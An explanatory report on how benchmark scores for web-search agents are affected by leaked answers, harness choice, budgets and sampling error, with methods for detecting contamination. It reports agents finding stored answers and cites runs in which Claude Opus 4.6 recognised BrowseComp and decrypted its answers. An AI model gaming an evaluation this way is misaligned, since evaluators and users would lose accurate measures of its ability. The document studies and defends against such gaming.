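In 2025, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE); SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They logged every source and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. They counted a question as affected if a source's address contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

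| Benchmark | Attempts per agent | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA | 1,792 (each question four times) | 1.9% to 4.2% |

On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the affected questions than on the others, and another's was about 20 points higher. The affected questions might have been easier, so the team blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaks raised the overall HLE score by 0.034 × 15, or about half a point.

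In the first comparison, the agents did no better on affected GPQA questions than on the rest. But in the repeat runs, blocking Hugging Face lowered one agent's accuracy on the affected questions.

The half-point figure covers only one website, and only copies with recognisable names. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell. However, the date limit removes legitimate new pages as well as leaks, and Perplexity's date filter depends on incomplete records. The rate also varies with the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

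Wang and colleagues used a broader check on six sets of medical questions. They used a model to check whether the pages that the agent had opened revealed the answer. With Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, they found such pages for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, and for 24% of those in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

They report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared in the search results (20.8%). The comparison assumes that both groups are equally hard. By the team's count, the agent saw a leaked answer on only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to its score.

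A suspicious address is weak evidence that the agent benefited from a leak. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent was less accurate on questions where such addresses appeared. Even seeing the answer may change the score little if the agent can already answer most of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. A leak helps most on questions the agent would otherwise get wrong, which are common on a hard benchmark such as BrowseComp.

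Those tests used exam questions, but Kapoor and colleagues looked at web tasks too. They had GPT-5 search the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems. On AssistantBench, a set of multi-step web tasks, they report eight cases in which an agent came across the stored answer in a dataset or a paper. They describe three of these cases, and in two the agent continued without using the answer.

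The count of eight may be too low. People checked samples of the runs that GPT-5 had flagged, but not the runs it hadn't flagged, and those samples concerned other kinds of behaviour. The review also left out GAIA and Online-Mind2Web, although both are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which the team runs.

### How Anthropic revised a published score

Anthropic published BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and lowered them on 6 March after an improved detection system flagged more runs. Some of the answers had come from benchmark material instead of the research the questions call for.

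| Setup | Runs flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents working together | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions; 8 answers were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points, but Anthropic adjusted them under different rules. The multi-agent score would have dropped to 85.94% if Anthropic had marked all 11 of the multi-agent answers wrong, and the single-agent score might have fallen by less if it had rerun those three questions.

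Rerunning is fairer to the agent because it estimates what the agent would have done without the leak (*v* in the formula, here 8 out of 11). With one attempt per question, though, the result depends partly on luck. Marking flagged answers wrong avoids the extra runs and gives a cautious score. Either rule is reasonable if, as with retries, it is the same for every agent.

Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so some of the scores its chart shows for runs with smaller token limits may still include leaked answers.

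The 0.24-point change is the effect of improving the detection system, not the whole effect of leaks. It comes from three single-agent cases that the new system found and the earlier one had missed, so it excludes cases that the earlier one had already caught. The model's HLE score with tools also fell, from 53.1% to 53.0%, after the improved system flagged three more runs.

### What each defence misses

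| Defence | What gets past it | Legitimate sources it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | Copies at addresses not on the list | Everything else on a blocked site |
| Filtering search terms | Leaks that appear in an ordinary search | Pages about other things with the same name |
| Withholding answers | Answers that other people work out and post | None |
| Marker strings | Copies without the marker | Almost none |
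| Reviewing trajectories | Leaks the reviewer overlooks or the log omits | None |
| Writing new questions | Leaks that appear after publication | None, but the questions can't cover older facts |

For HLE, Anthropic blocks any web address that contains one of 27 patterns. Some patterns match a single paper or post, while others cover whole sites, including Hugging Face. The list applies to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages, since a search result can show an answer even when the page is blocked.

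Few HLE questions are likely to need Hugging Face, but a BrowseComp or GAIA question about an AI model might. For GAIA, a tester can check whether a blocklist blocks any page on the routes to the answer that the question writers recorded. Even if it doesn't, it might block a different page that an agent would have used.

A harness can also reject searches that contain the benchmark's name, but an agent can still find a copy by searching for the words of the question. The filter can also hinder legitimate research. Gaia is also the name of a European space telescope, so a filter on that word could make an astronomy question harder. Telling the agent not to look for the answers doesn't block any sources, but Angulo and colleagues do not accept this as a safeguard because it relies on the agent's obedience.

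Withholding answers protects only GAIA's 300 private questions, and only until someone solves them and posts the results. HLE and GPQA instead make people request access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other users had uploaded unrestricted copies, which caused the leaks they measured.

A marker string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that AI developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. A search engine can still show pages that contain the string, but a tester could look for it in everything the agent retrieved. However, Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the marker removed.

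Reviewing trajectories is the only one of these defences that can show what the agent read. For its HLE test, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript. People then checked the transcripts it flagged and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. This process doesn't catch cases that the model misses. On one medical benchmark, the automatic check by Wang and colleagues found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified, with no false alarms. Commercial agents are harder to review because they often hide their search records. The team could see only these agents' answers, a summary and the addresses visited.

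A trajectory also doesn't always show when an answer came from memory. An agent may recall an answer from training and then search for a page that confirms it, which looks much like research.

Using new questions addresses both memorized answers and existing leaks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks only about facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that every model tested scored below 2% on it without tools. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People took about as long on the new questions as on BrowseComp's and solved a similar share, so the new set does not seem harder for people to research.

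The Decoder attributes the drop to the loss of memorised knowledge. That is probably the main cause, but new questions also remove leaked answers that agents could have found by searching, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Search engines may also have indexed fewer pages about recent events, although this would have affected the human testers too.

The protection wears off after publication, as people copy and discuss the questions. Testing may speed this up. A forum post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, argues that search engines index the traces agents leave on the web during tests, so each round of testing adds material for later agents to find. The post raises this as a concern but does not measure it. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can also spread a benchmark's contents, yet they published their own complete logs so that others could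 check the work. Giving logs to auditors on request would keep most of the benefit with less risk.

### How far leaks can move a score

Most of the measured effects are small: 0.24 points in each of Anthropic's BrowseComp revisions, about half a point for the Perplexity agents on HLE, and at most two points from the leaked answers recorded on the 149 HLE questions. MedMCQA may be an exception, because Tongyi DeepResearch was right on about 95% of the questions whose answers it had seen and about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, that 10-point gap on 24% of the questions added roughly 2.5 points to its overall score.

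Even one or two questions can matter in a close comparison. *MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method for choosing an agent's first tool raises Claude 4 Sonnet's GAIA score from 55.34% to 57.28%, which fits 57 and 59 correct answers out of 103. Two copied answers would be enough to produce that gain, though nothing suggests that leaks caused it.

These estimates cover only the leaks that someone found. An agent that answers 1,060 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly scores 83.7%, whether it researched all of those answers or researched 900 and copied 160. Judging by the score alone, any number of the correct answers could have been copied.

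A tester who knows a detector's recall, the share of real leaks it finds, can estimate how many it missed. If a detector with 83.3% recall flags ten runs, there were probably about 12 leaks. But that recall counts only leaks that human reviewers recognised, and a rate measured on medical exam questions may not hold for BrowseComp. Rerunning the test with a longer blocklist gives further evidence, although a lower score could also mean that the list blocked pages the agent legitimately needed.

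A published score should come with the blocklist, the method used to review runs, the number of runs flagged and the rule for scoring them. Angulo and colleagues propose a reporting form that accepts "unknown" as an entry, so a tester who did not check for leaks can say so. They also had two coders examine how 41 model reports and evaluation papers dealt with five kinds of contamination, including answers found during the test. The coders often disagreed about individual entries, but no document covered all five kinds.

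## Comparing agents by their scores

A leaderboard usually lists each agent as a model name and a percentage. A seven-point gap between two agents could reflect a difference in how well the models use the web, but it could also come from the harnesses, the choice of questions, the budget, chance, judge errors, expired tasks or leaked answers.

### The same model in different harnesses

In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2025 results for GAIA, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% at its high reasoning setting in one harness, and the test cost $666. In another harness, it scored 57.6% for $1,686. On the 165 validation questions the leaderboard uses, these scores correspond to 107 and 95 correct answers, or about $6 and $18 per correct answer. Both results are now historical. The harness may explain only part of the gap, because the reasoning settings may also differ.

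However, a higher reasoning setting doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, compared lower and higher settings of four models in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

The choice of harness can also determine which model looks better. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the Browser Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a tester who tried only one harness would have favoured one company's models. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost $1,577, but their success rates differed by only two percentage points, or about six of the 300 tasks.

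The harness also affects the scores of newer models. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models handle unfamiliar interactive environments. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company's harness changes two settings to match real use more closely, and that the changes do not target this test.

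BrowseComp, which unlike ARC-AGI-3 is a web test, has a similar case. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published scores, lists GPT-5.4 at 82.7% in OpenAI's own test. Parallel, which sells web search for agents, ran GPT-5.4 in a harness with a limit of 25 searches and page fetches. It scored 53% and 51% with two of Parallel's search services, 42% with Tavily's and 40% with Exa's. Parallel has an interest in how the search services rank, but all four scores are about 30 to 43 points below OpenAI's, even though the model has the same name in all five results.

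The harness may matter more as models improve. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, describes ShellBench, which tests models in several harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. The tasks use workspaces with emails, calendar exports and receipts, not the live web. 林 (2026) reports, in the Chinese-language *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成*, that the choice of model affected the results more than the harness did overall, but the harness made a significant difference for the more capable models.

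Sometimes a single score combines the work of two models. When a safety filter stops Claude Fable 5 in the middle of a run, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over (R&D World, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 85.0% when answers from the replacement models counted and 79.0% when they counted as failures (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). The filter mostly stopped tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, so it probably affects few BrowseComp questions, but testers should state which rule they used when they publish a score.

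A model's name may not identify exactly which model was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that resellers can supply versions with different numerical precision under the same name. Testers should therefore also record the provider.

### Attempts, budgets and numbers of agents

Suppose an agent always solves 40% of a benchmark's questions, never solves 20%, and solves the other 40% half the time. Three ways of counting give three different scores:

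| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 60% |
| At least one of three attempts is right | 75% |
| All three attempts are right | 45% |

The 75% figure applies to a user who can recognise the right answer among three. A user who can't check the answers needs an agent that chooses one, and that agent will usually score below 75%. The 45% figure applies to a user who needs the same task done correctly every time.

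A score for several attempts also depends on whether the agent fails on the same questions each time. If the same agent had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, at least one of three attempts would be right on 93.6% of questions, and all three on only 21.6%. In practice, agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. In the office tasks described earlier, Artificial Analysis found that 29% to 54% of the points each of four models lost were on items it got wrong in every attempt. Readers can't convert one kind of score into another, so reports should give the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

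Developers also publish several BrowseComp scores for the same model. The table uses Steel.dev's figures, except for Claude Mythos 5, whose scores come from R&D World.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 56.6%, standard single attempt | 73.1%, "heavy thinking" mode |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0%, standard | 67.5%, with context management |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0%, simple context folding | 78.6%, "discard-all" context management |
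| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0%, one agent | 93.3%, several agents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3%, one agent | 88.5%, several agents |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9%, one agent | 78.4%, several agents |

Context management is how the harness responds when a long search fills the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness can summarise earlier pages, delete some of them, or clear the history and let the model continue. GLM-4.7 gained 15.5 points this way, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

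Settings can also reverse a ranking. With one agent each, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 3.7 points, but Opus 4.8 with several agents scores half a point more than Mythos 5 with one. A table that lists Opus 4.8's highest published score beside Mythos 5's single-agent score would put the models in the wrong order, even though both scores are accurate.

Parallel's results for its own research service show the effect of a bigger budget more directly. On a fixed random sample of 100 questions, the service scored 45% in its basic "Ultra" version and 51%, 56% and 58% in versions called 2x, 4x and 8x. If the names reflect the amount of computation, the first doubling added six percentage points and the last added only two. A fair comparison would give every agent the same budget or report each agent's scores at several budgets.

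Developers do not always compare models at the same effort setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model at extra-high effort with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort on a coding benchmark. Medium effort may have been Gemini's best setting, in which case the comparison is between the two models' best results.

OpenAI states that it reports each model's highest score across effort settings. This suits a buyer who will use the best setting, but chance can slightly inflate the score. If a model's true BrowseComp score were 90% at each of four settings, the measured scores would vary by chance, and the highest could be up to 0.9 points too high on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

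### Question sets and error bars

Scores reported under the same benchmark name often come from different sets of questions. The table below gives the number of questions in each common version and the 95% margin of error for agents that score 60% and 90%.

| Question set | Questions | Margin at 60% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, private test set | 300 | ±5.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| GAIA, validation set | 165 | ±7.5 points | ±4.6 points |
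| GAIA, text-only questions | 103 | ±9.5 points | ±5.8 points |
| GAIA-Web | 90 | ±10.1 points | ±6.2 points |
| BrowseComp, all questions | 1,266 | ±2.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| BrowseComp, sample | 200 | ±6.8 points | ±4.2 points |
| BrowseComp, sample | 120 | ±8.8 points | ±5.4 points |
| BrowseComp, Parallel's sample | 100 | ±9.6 points | ±5.9 points |

A random sample like Parallel's makes a score less precise but does not bias it. A selected subset can also bias it. An agent that solves 70% of GAIA's level 1 and 2 questions and 40% of level 3 would score 70% on GAIA-Web, which has no level 3 questions. It would score 66.5% on the 103 text-only questions, 12 of which are level 3. Both scores are correct, but they differ by 3.5 points because the subsets have different shares of level 3 questions.

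The margins come from a standard formula. If an agent's success rate is *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a score of 60% on 90 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 90), or 10.1 percentage points. This formula is valid if the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The score is then consistent with a true success rate of about 50% to 70% on such questions. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

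The formula becomes unreliable when a score on a small test set is close to 100%. For 98 correct answers out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 100.7%. Testers can instead use a method such as the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%.

The margin of error accounts only for chance. A biased judge or a blocked website can shift a score by more than the margin, and adding questions would not reduce that shift.

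### Testing both agents on the same questions

Two agents' margins of error can overlap even when one agent is clearly better, because much of the uncertainty comes from the questions, and both agents face the same ones. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, but the difference between them may hardly change.

To use this, a tester counts the questions on which the agents disagree. Let *b* be the number that only agent A solved and *c* the number that only agent B solved, out of *n*. The difference between their scores is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, and its 95% margin is about

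1.96 × √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*

Suppose agent A solves 110 of GAIA's 165 validation questions and agent B solves 99, so A leads by 6.7 points. If the agents had faced different random sets of 165 questions, the margin of error would be 10.4 points, and the lead could easily be luck. If they faced the same questions, and only A solved 17 of them while only B solved 6, the margin of error would fall to 5.6 points, and the lead would be larger than chance would normally produce.

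The gain depends on how similar the agents are. If A solved 40 questions that B missed, and B solved 29 that A missed, the lead would still be 6.7 points, but the margin of error would be 9.8. It therefore takes more questions to separate agents with very different strengths.

On live websites, the agents should also run in the same period, ideally with their tasks interleaved, because the formula cannot detect a change in the web that helps or hurts only one of them.

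Claude Opus 4's two GAIA results differ by 12 questions, or 7.3 percentage points. If readers don't know which questions each run solved, the margin of error on that difference is 10.5 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Kapoor and colleagues published their agents' logs, so readers can compare the runs question by question and get a narrower margin. Most developers publish only a percentage, which doesn't allow this comparison.

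Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* describes a more recent test, in which the vendor ran models in its own open-source harness on 100 live-web tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 80% and GPT-5.5, the next best, completed 68%. If each model had been given different tasks, the margin of error on that 12-point gap would be 12.0 points, just enough to leave the result in doubt. Because the models were given the same tasks, the margin is probably smaller. All the models also used the same harness, which makes the comparison cleaner than most, though another harness might suit GPT-5.5 better.

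### Repeated runs and reliability

Some of an agent's answers change from one run to the next, and averaging scores over several runs of the whole benchmark reduces the effect of this variation. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few questions.

The agent described above always solves 40% of questions, never solves 20%, and solves the rest half the time. On 165 questions, its score in a single run would normally fall within 4.8 points of its long-run average on those questions. Averaging five runs narrows this margin to 2.2 points. But the margin for estimating its score on similar questions in general falls only from 7.5 points to 6.1, because all five runs use the same 165 questions.

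Repeated runs are enough to show that agent A beats agent B on GAIA's validation set, but to show that A is better at questions like these in general, a tester also needs more questions.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports reliability separately from accuracy for 15 agents. It includes how consistent an agent's results are across repeated runs and how well the agent copes with changes to the wording or format of a task. Higher is better on both scales, and 1 is the maximum. The table shows five of the agents:

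| Accuracy | Consistency of results | Coping with changed prompts | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The most and least accurate agents are equally consistent, but the least accurate, at 12.9%, is consistent mainly because it usually fails. Consistency is more useful for comparing the more accurate agents. The agents with 68.5% and 62.8% accuracy are less than six percentage points apart, but the second agent's results change much more between runs.

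The overall score is the average of three groups of measures: consistency, robustness, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. Accuracy is not included, so an agent with 25.7% accuracy ranks fifth of 15, ahead of one with 62.8%. The ranking is useful for choosing between agents that are already accurate enough, but it is misleading as a list of the best agents.

The strongest models are still inconsistent. 林 reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on ShellBench but succeeded three times in a row under identical conditions in fewer than half of cases. Rubio-Licht reports that agents based on the leading models fail four in ten ShellBench tasks on average.

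Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero. In a simulated test, they found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. Two agents with the same success rate can therefore pose very different risks to a user.

Repeating a live-web test can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent an average of more than $450 per agent on Online-Mind2Web, the most expensive of their nine benchmarks, and left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Fable 5's run on 100 tasks for Browser Use cost $580.87, or about $7.26 for each task it completed. A tester with a fixed budget may learn more from one run on 300 tasks than from three runs on 100, unless the user cares mainly about consistency.

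### The best published scores in late 2026

BrowseComp scores have risen quickly. In the original 2025 tests, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's Deep Research answered 51.5%. OpenAI notes that it had trained Deep Research for this type of task. By mid-2026 the best systems had reached about 90%. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, R&D World and Steel.dev.

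| Model | BrowseComp score | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | Several agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | Best result at any effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | As listed by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | Best result at any effort |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | As listed by OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 86.3% | Several agents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Search, Python and browsing |
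| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max (open weights) | 83.4% | One attempt, maximum thinking |
| GLM-5.1 (open weights) | 79.3% | With context management |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open weights) | 78.6% | "Discard-all" context management |

The table is not a reliable ranking. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 points, or about 14 questions out of 1,266. This lead would exceed the margin of error only if the two models disagreed on about 50 questions or fewer, and the percentages don't show how many they disagreed on. Claude Opus 5 scores between them, so the three are best treated as tied. Astra's 4.1-point lead over Fable 5 is too large for chance alone to explain, but differences in harness or effort could account for it.

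Mythos 5 scored highest, at 93.3%, but it used several agents working together. OpenAI does not say how many agents produced Astra's 91.5%, so these two scores do not show which company's model is better at research. The single-agent score of 88.0% is the fairer comparison for a user who plans to run one agent.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few points behind. Kimi K2.6's 86.3% comes from a hosted service that coordinates many agents, so downloading the model alone doesn't provide the same system. DeepSeek's 83.4% on a single attempt is a better guide to what a downloaded model can do, though results still depend on the user's search tool. Steel.dev last updated its list on 28 May 2026, and newer open models may do better.

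Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest Gemini model on that list, and OpenAI's table has no BrowseComp score for the later Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers therefore can't use these figures to compare Google's latest models with Astra or Opus 5.

Scores on GAIA and Online-Mind2Web are harder to track because developers no longer report them routinely. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra include BrowseComp but not GAIA or Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI does say that Astra, with an updated harness, completes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol "on the Mind2Web benchmark". That figure measures speed, and it reflects changes to both the model and the harness.

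The best systems on GAIA's own leaderboard have reached about 92%, the same as the human annotators. The best agent on Princeton's reliability page is 79.2% accurate. The 13-point gap is a poor measure of progress because the two leaderboards use different questions and harnesses, and some developers on GAIA's leaderboard have built systems specifically for GAIA. Which number to quote depends on whether the reader wants the best GAIA system or an agent tested under shared conditions.

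### What a score near the ceiling can still show

Once agents score above 90%, counting failures is more useful than counting successes. GPT-6 Astra missed about 108 BrowseComp questions, 11% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed about 122. Moving from 90% to 95% would halve the failures, although the change looks small on a chart.

Some of the counted failures may come from flawed questions. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong or ambiguous, as in the audited sample from BrowseComp-Plus, a correct agent could be marked wrong on about 63 of the 1,266 questions. Subtracting these would leave about 45 genuine failures for Astra and 58 for Sol. The practical ceiling would be around 95%, and a score of 99% would be suspect because the agent would have to match many of the wrong answers. It could do so by finding leaked answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*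 (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

A careful agent can score higher than the 92% that human annotators scored on GAIA. An agent that scores 92% makes errors about as often as the annotators did, but not necessarily on the same questions.

A few unusual tasks can decide how the top agents rank. In the office test by Artificial Analysis, two of the 52 tasks require the agent to follow a line on the screen. These two tasks account for all the points Claude Opus 5.5 lost and more than 80% of those lost by each of the other three leading models. On the remaining 50 tasks, the four models scored between 99.5% and 100%. Their ranking therefore depends on how well they trace a line, which few people would consider the most important part of office work.

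Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and adding more of the steps that agents had failed. None of these methods produced fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use. Making a saturated benchmark harder can change what it tests, so a new kind of task may be better than a more awkward version of the old one.

Agents that succeed equally often can still differ in cost and speed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra both scored 98%, but an attempt cost $2.90 with Opus and $0.17 with Terra. Opus took an estimated 7.8 minutes per task and Terra 1.9. A company with thousands of documents to edit would care much more about these differences than about a fraction of a point in the score.

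A near-ceiling benchmark also remains useful for checking changes to an agent. If an agent that normally scores 91% on BrowseComp drops to 80% after a harness update, something has probably broken, since the drop is far larger than the margin of error. The same 1,266 questions can also be used to rank smaller and cheaper models clearly, because those models still have room to improve even when the largest ones are tied.

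### A low rating that is not a success rate

Agents can score above 90% on benchmarks while news reports describe them as poor at browsing. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* reported that none of 45 agents had achieved the maximum score of 20 in a study by the company Decodo. That score measures something different from a benchmark's success rate.

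*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Decodo rated each product from 0 to 2 on ten functions, such as filling in forms, making purchases, remembering earlier sessions and running scheduled tasks. Researchers first scored how clearly the vendor's public material documented each function. They then tested selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, time-outs and unfinished tasks.

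A product can therefore lose points because it lacks a feature or because its vendor has not documented the feature, even if it completes every task it attempts. Claude for Chrome's score of 18 does not mean that it completes 90% of web tasks. Similarly, the average of 0.43 out of 2 for purchases does not mean that agents complete about a fifth of purchases. Six products got full marks in that category, accounting for 12 of the roughly 19 points awarded. The other 39 shared about seven points, so many of them must have scored zero.

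Decodo also gives points for asking the user to confirm before an irreversible action. In an unattended benchmark, an agent that asks permission before a purchase might never finish and would then count as a failure, even though many users would want it to ask. Of the 35 products with documented multi-step automation, 51% had no documented confirmation step. That is useful to know when choosing a product, but a success rate doesn't show it.

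ClawBench gives better evidence of agents' weakness on everyday tasks because it measures how many they complete on live sites. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, while Zhang and colleagues put agents' scores on older benchmarks at 65% to 75%. Steel.dev lists the same model at 74.7% on BrowseComp, which only requires finding facts.
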